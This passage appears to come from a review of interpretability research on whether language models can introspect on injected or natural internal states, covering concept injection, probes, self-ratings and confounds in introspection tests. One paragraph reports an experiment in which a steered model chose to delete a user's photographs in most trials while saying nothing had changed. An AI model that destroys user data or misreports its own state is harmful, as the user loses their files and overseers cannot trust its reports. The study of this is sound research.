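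A probe can succeed where the model fails because the researcher trains the probe on labelled examples, so it can use whichever direction best separates pain from sadness. The model's answer depends on its fixed weights, which may not use that direction. Injecting the "ocean" direction at Llama's last layer made the ocean option about nine times as likely, partly because Llama's altered text also mentioned the ocean. Injecting the pain direction there barely changed the likelihood of the pain option.

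Ferrara then trained a small set of additional weights to report the injected state, keeping the visible text identical in every condition. The trained models identified the state correctly in every test on new tasks. But in a separate experiment, models trained on six directions were almost entirely unable to name five others. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time, because pain was the closest direction it had learned. The training had connected particular directions to particular labels, with little sign that the models had learned a general way to put internal states into words.

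Without the extra training, the 32-billion-parameter model always answered that nothing had changed, although the direction affected its choices. Offered a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, it chose to delete the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under sadness. The label "pain" may be wrong, since in Llama the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but no words for physical pain. A mislabelled emotion should still have led the model to report some other change.

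Injecting at a different layer didn't make pain reportable. Ferrara tried layers 8 and 24 in Llama and layers 8 and 22 in the smaller Qwen model, and on an eleven-option question no injected state was the top answer in more than 3 of 60 trials. Early injection influenced some forced choices between two labels. At layer 8, for example, injecting the sadness direction made Llama choose sadness over fear 18 percentage points more often than the text alone did. Pain had no such effect at any of these layers.

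### Ratings of states that nobody injected

Injection creates unusual activations, so a model might report its ordinary states better than its injected ones. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models during everyday conversations to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared the ratings with probe measurements of the corresponding directions in the models' activations.

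The digit that Llama-3.2-3B would write hardly varied. Martorell and Bianchi therefore computed an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

r = Σᵢ i · P(i), with i from 0 to 9

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4, the written answer is 6 but the expected rating is 6.4. Across the four states, the rank correlation between the expected rating and a probe of the model's previous response was between 0.40 and 0.76. Steering the model along the probe's direction also changed the expected rating.

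The probes came from layers 10 to 16 of 28, or 36% to 57% of depth. Martorell and Bianchi searched only the middle 60% of the model for the best layer, to avoid layers that mostly track grammar, so these depths don't show that early or late layers would do worse.

In a later version of the study, retitled *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi now warn against relying on models' self-ratings. Using eight models and 100 conversations, they find that asking for a rating shifts the state that the probe measures. The ratings track the probe mainly after the question, so they may describe a state that the question helped to create. Even then, the average rank correlation was 0.44 for happiness, 0.39 for interest and only about 0.1 for focus and impulsivity.

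### What can pass for introspection

A model can appear to detect an injection if the injected vector makes it say "yes" more often to any question. Experiments usually control for this by asking unrelated questions to which the answer is obviously "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This control can miss even a strong bias, because the probability of "yes" starts near zero and barely rises. In Thebes's experiment, injecting "cat" multiplied the odds of "yes" to the question about injected thoughts by about 150. The same bias would have raised the probability of "yes" on the control questions only from 0.001% to about 0.15%.

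Comparing odds instead of percentages still favors detection, since the odds on the control questions rose only about fivefold. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found less reassuring evidence when they used questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection shifted the answers to those questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with at most 39.1 for questions about the injection. With some prompts, it shifted answers to the confusing questions more than answers about the injection.

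Lindsey's results show that counting only "yes" answers can greatly overstate how often a model notices an injected concept. When Claude was asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, injecting a concept raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 replies suggested that Claude had noticed the concept itself.

That comparison also shows how much the original prompt primes the model, and the effect of priming varies between models. The document about introspection helped Qwen but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy below chance means that the injection still affected Llama's answer, but made it less likely to say "yes". When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen more vaguely whether any concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text gave the best result, 84%. A longer first turn gives the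 researcher more tokens to inject into, so some of the benefit of a document may come from its length rather than its content.

A strong injection can also make a model talk about a concept without recognising it as part of its own state. Ferrara tested this by keeping the pain direction active while the model either described itself or judged a neutral passage by someone else. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of the reports about itself and 38.3% of the judgements about the passage. The first figure alone would have looked like successful introspection. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports about themselves.

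*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used even stronger injections, three to six times the length of the original activation. If the added vector is at right angles to that activation, the original accounts for only 3% to 10% of the result's squared length. Size alone did not produce correct reports, since random vectors of the same length led to the right position in 0% to 7% of trials. Replacing the word in the text with the concept's name did little better.

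The researchers take the random vectors as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But the comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers had selected only the concepts for success. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also cite Shashwat Singh and colleagues, who found that models that detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text. Such models might detect that something is odd without identifying the oddity as internal.

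### Comparing the depths

| Study and model | Depth at which the state was set | Depth at which it was readable or used |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Opus 4.1, naming a thought | Best at about 67% | Not located |
| Lindsey, Opus 4.1, accepting a word as intended | Best slightly past 50% | Not located |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, three models | Best at 0–8% | Gate heads at 41–64%, router heads at 53–67% |
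| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 33–66% | "Yes" from about 75%, strongest at 91–97% |
| Ferrara, Llama 8B | 50%, also 25% and 75% | Readable from just after the 50% injection to the end, but pain not named |
| Martorell and Bianchi, Llama 3B | 36–57% | Same layers, with no search near the ends |

The gate and router heads best fit the idea of a middle region. They lie inside Claude's workspace range, and intervening on them changes the report. They are at about the same depth as the heads that carry injected J-lens concepts in Claude, most of which are in the first half of that range. However, the two studies did not search all layers evenly for their heads, except in the test of individual router heads.

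The early injections in the same study are consistent with this, because a change made at the first layer can persist through to the heads that read it. They show that the best layer for an injection need not be the layer that produces the report. Lindsey's peak, two-thirds of the way through the model, may be so much later because Claude had to name the concept, whereas the smaller models only had to find which token had changed. A damaged or unrecognisable concept could still show which token that was. Nobody has tested this by giving one model both tasks and injecting the same concepts at every layer.

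Other evidence for early layers is harder to reconcile with a middle region. The forced choices shifted with injection at layer 8, and Ferrara cites Ely Hahami and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to injected changes only in early layers. But an early vector may still carry the word the researcher used to build it, so the model could be reacting to something close to its input.

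The Qwen result does not settle whether there is a middle region. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues chose layers 21 to 42 because earlier work suggested that middle layers process concepts, and their lens tracks the answer rather than the concept. The late drop occurs close to where Claude's workspace ends, but it could reflect any process that makes "no" the next word.

The self-report failures in Ferrara's study came from injections at 50% to 59% of depth, well inside the range where Claude's reportable content lies. They count against the simple idea that a model can report whatever its middle layers hold, but they are compatible with the narrower finding in Claude that the J-space part of a concept vector produced reports while the rest produced few. Ferrara did not measure how much of the pain direction lies in the J-space of these models. If very little of it does, injecting at another layer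 probably would not help, because the obstacle would be the direction itself.
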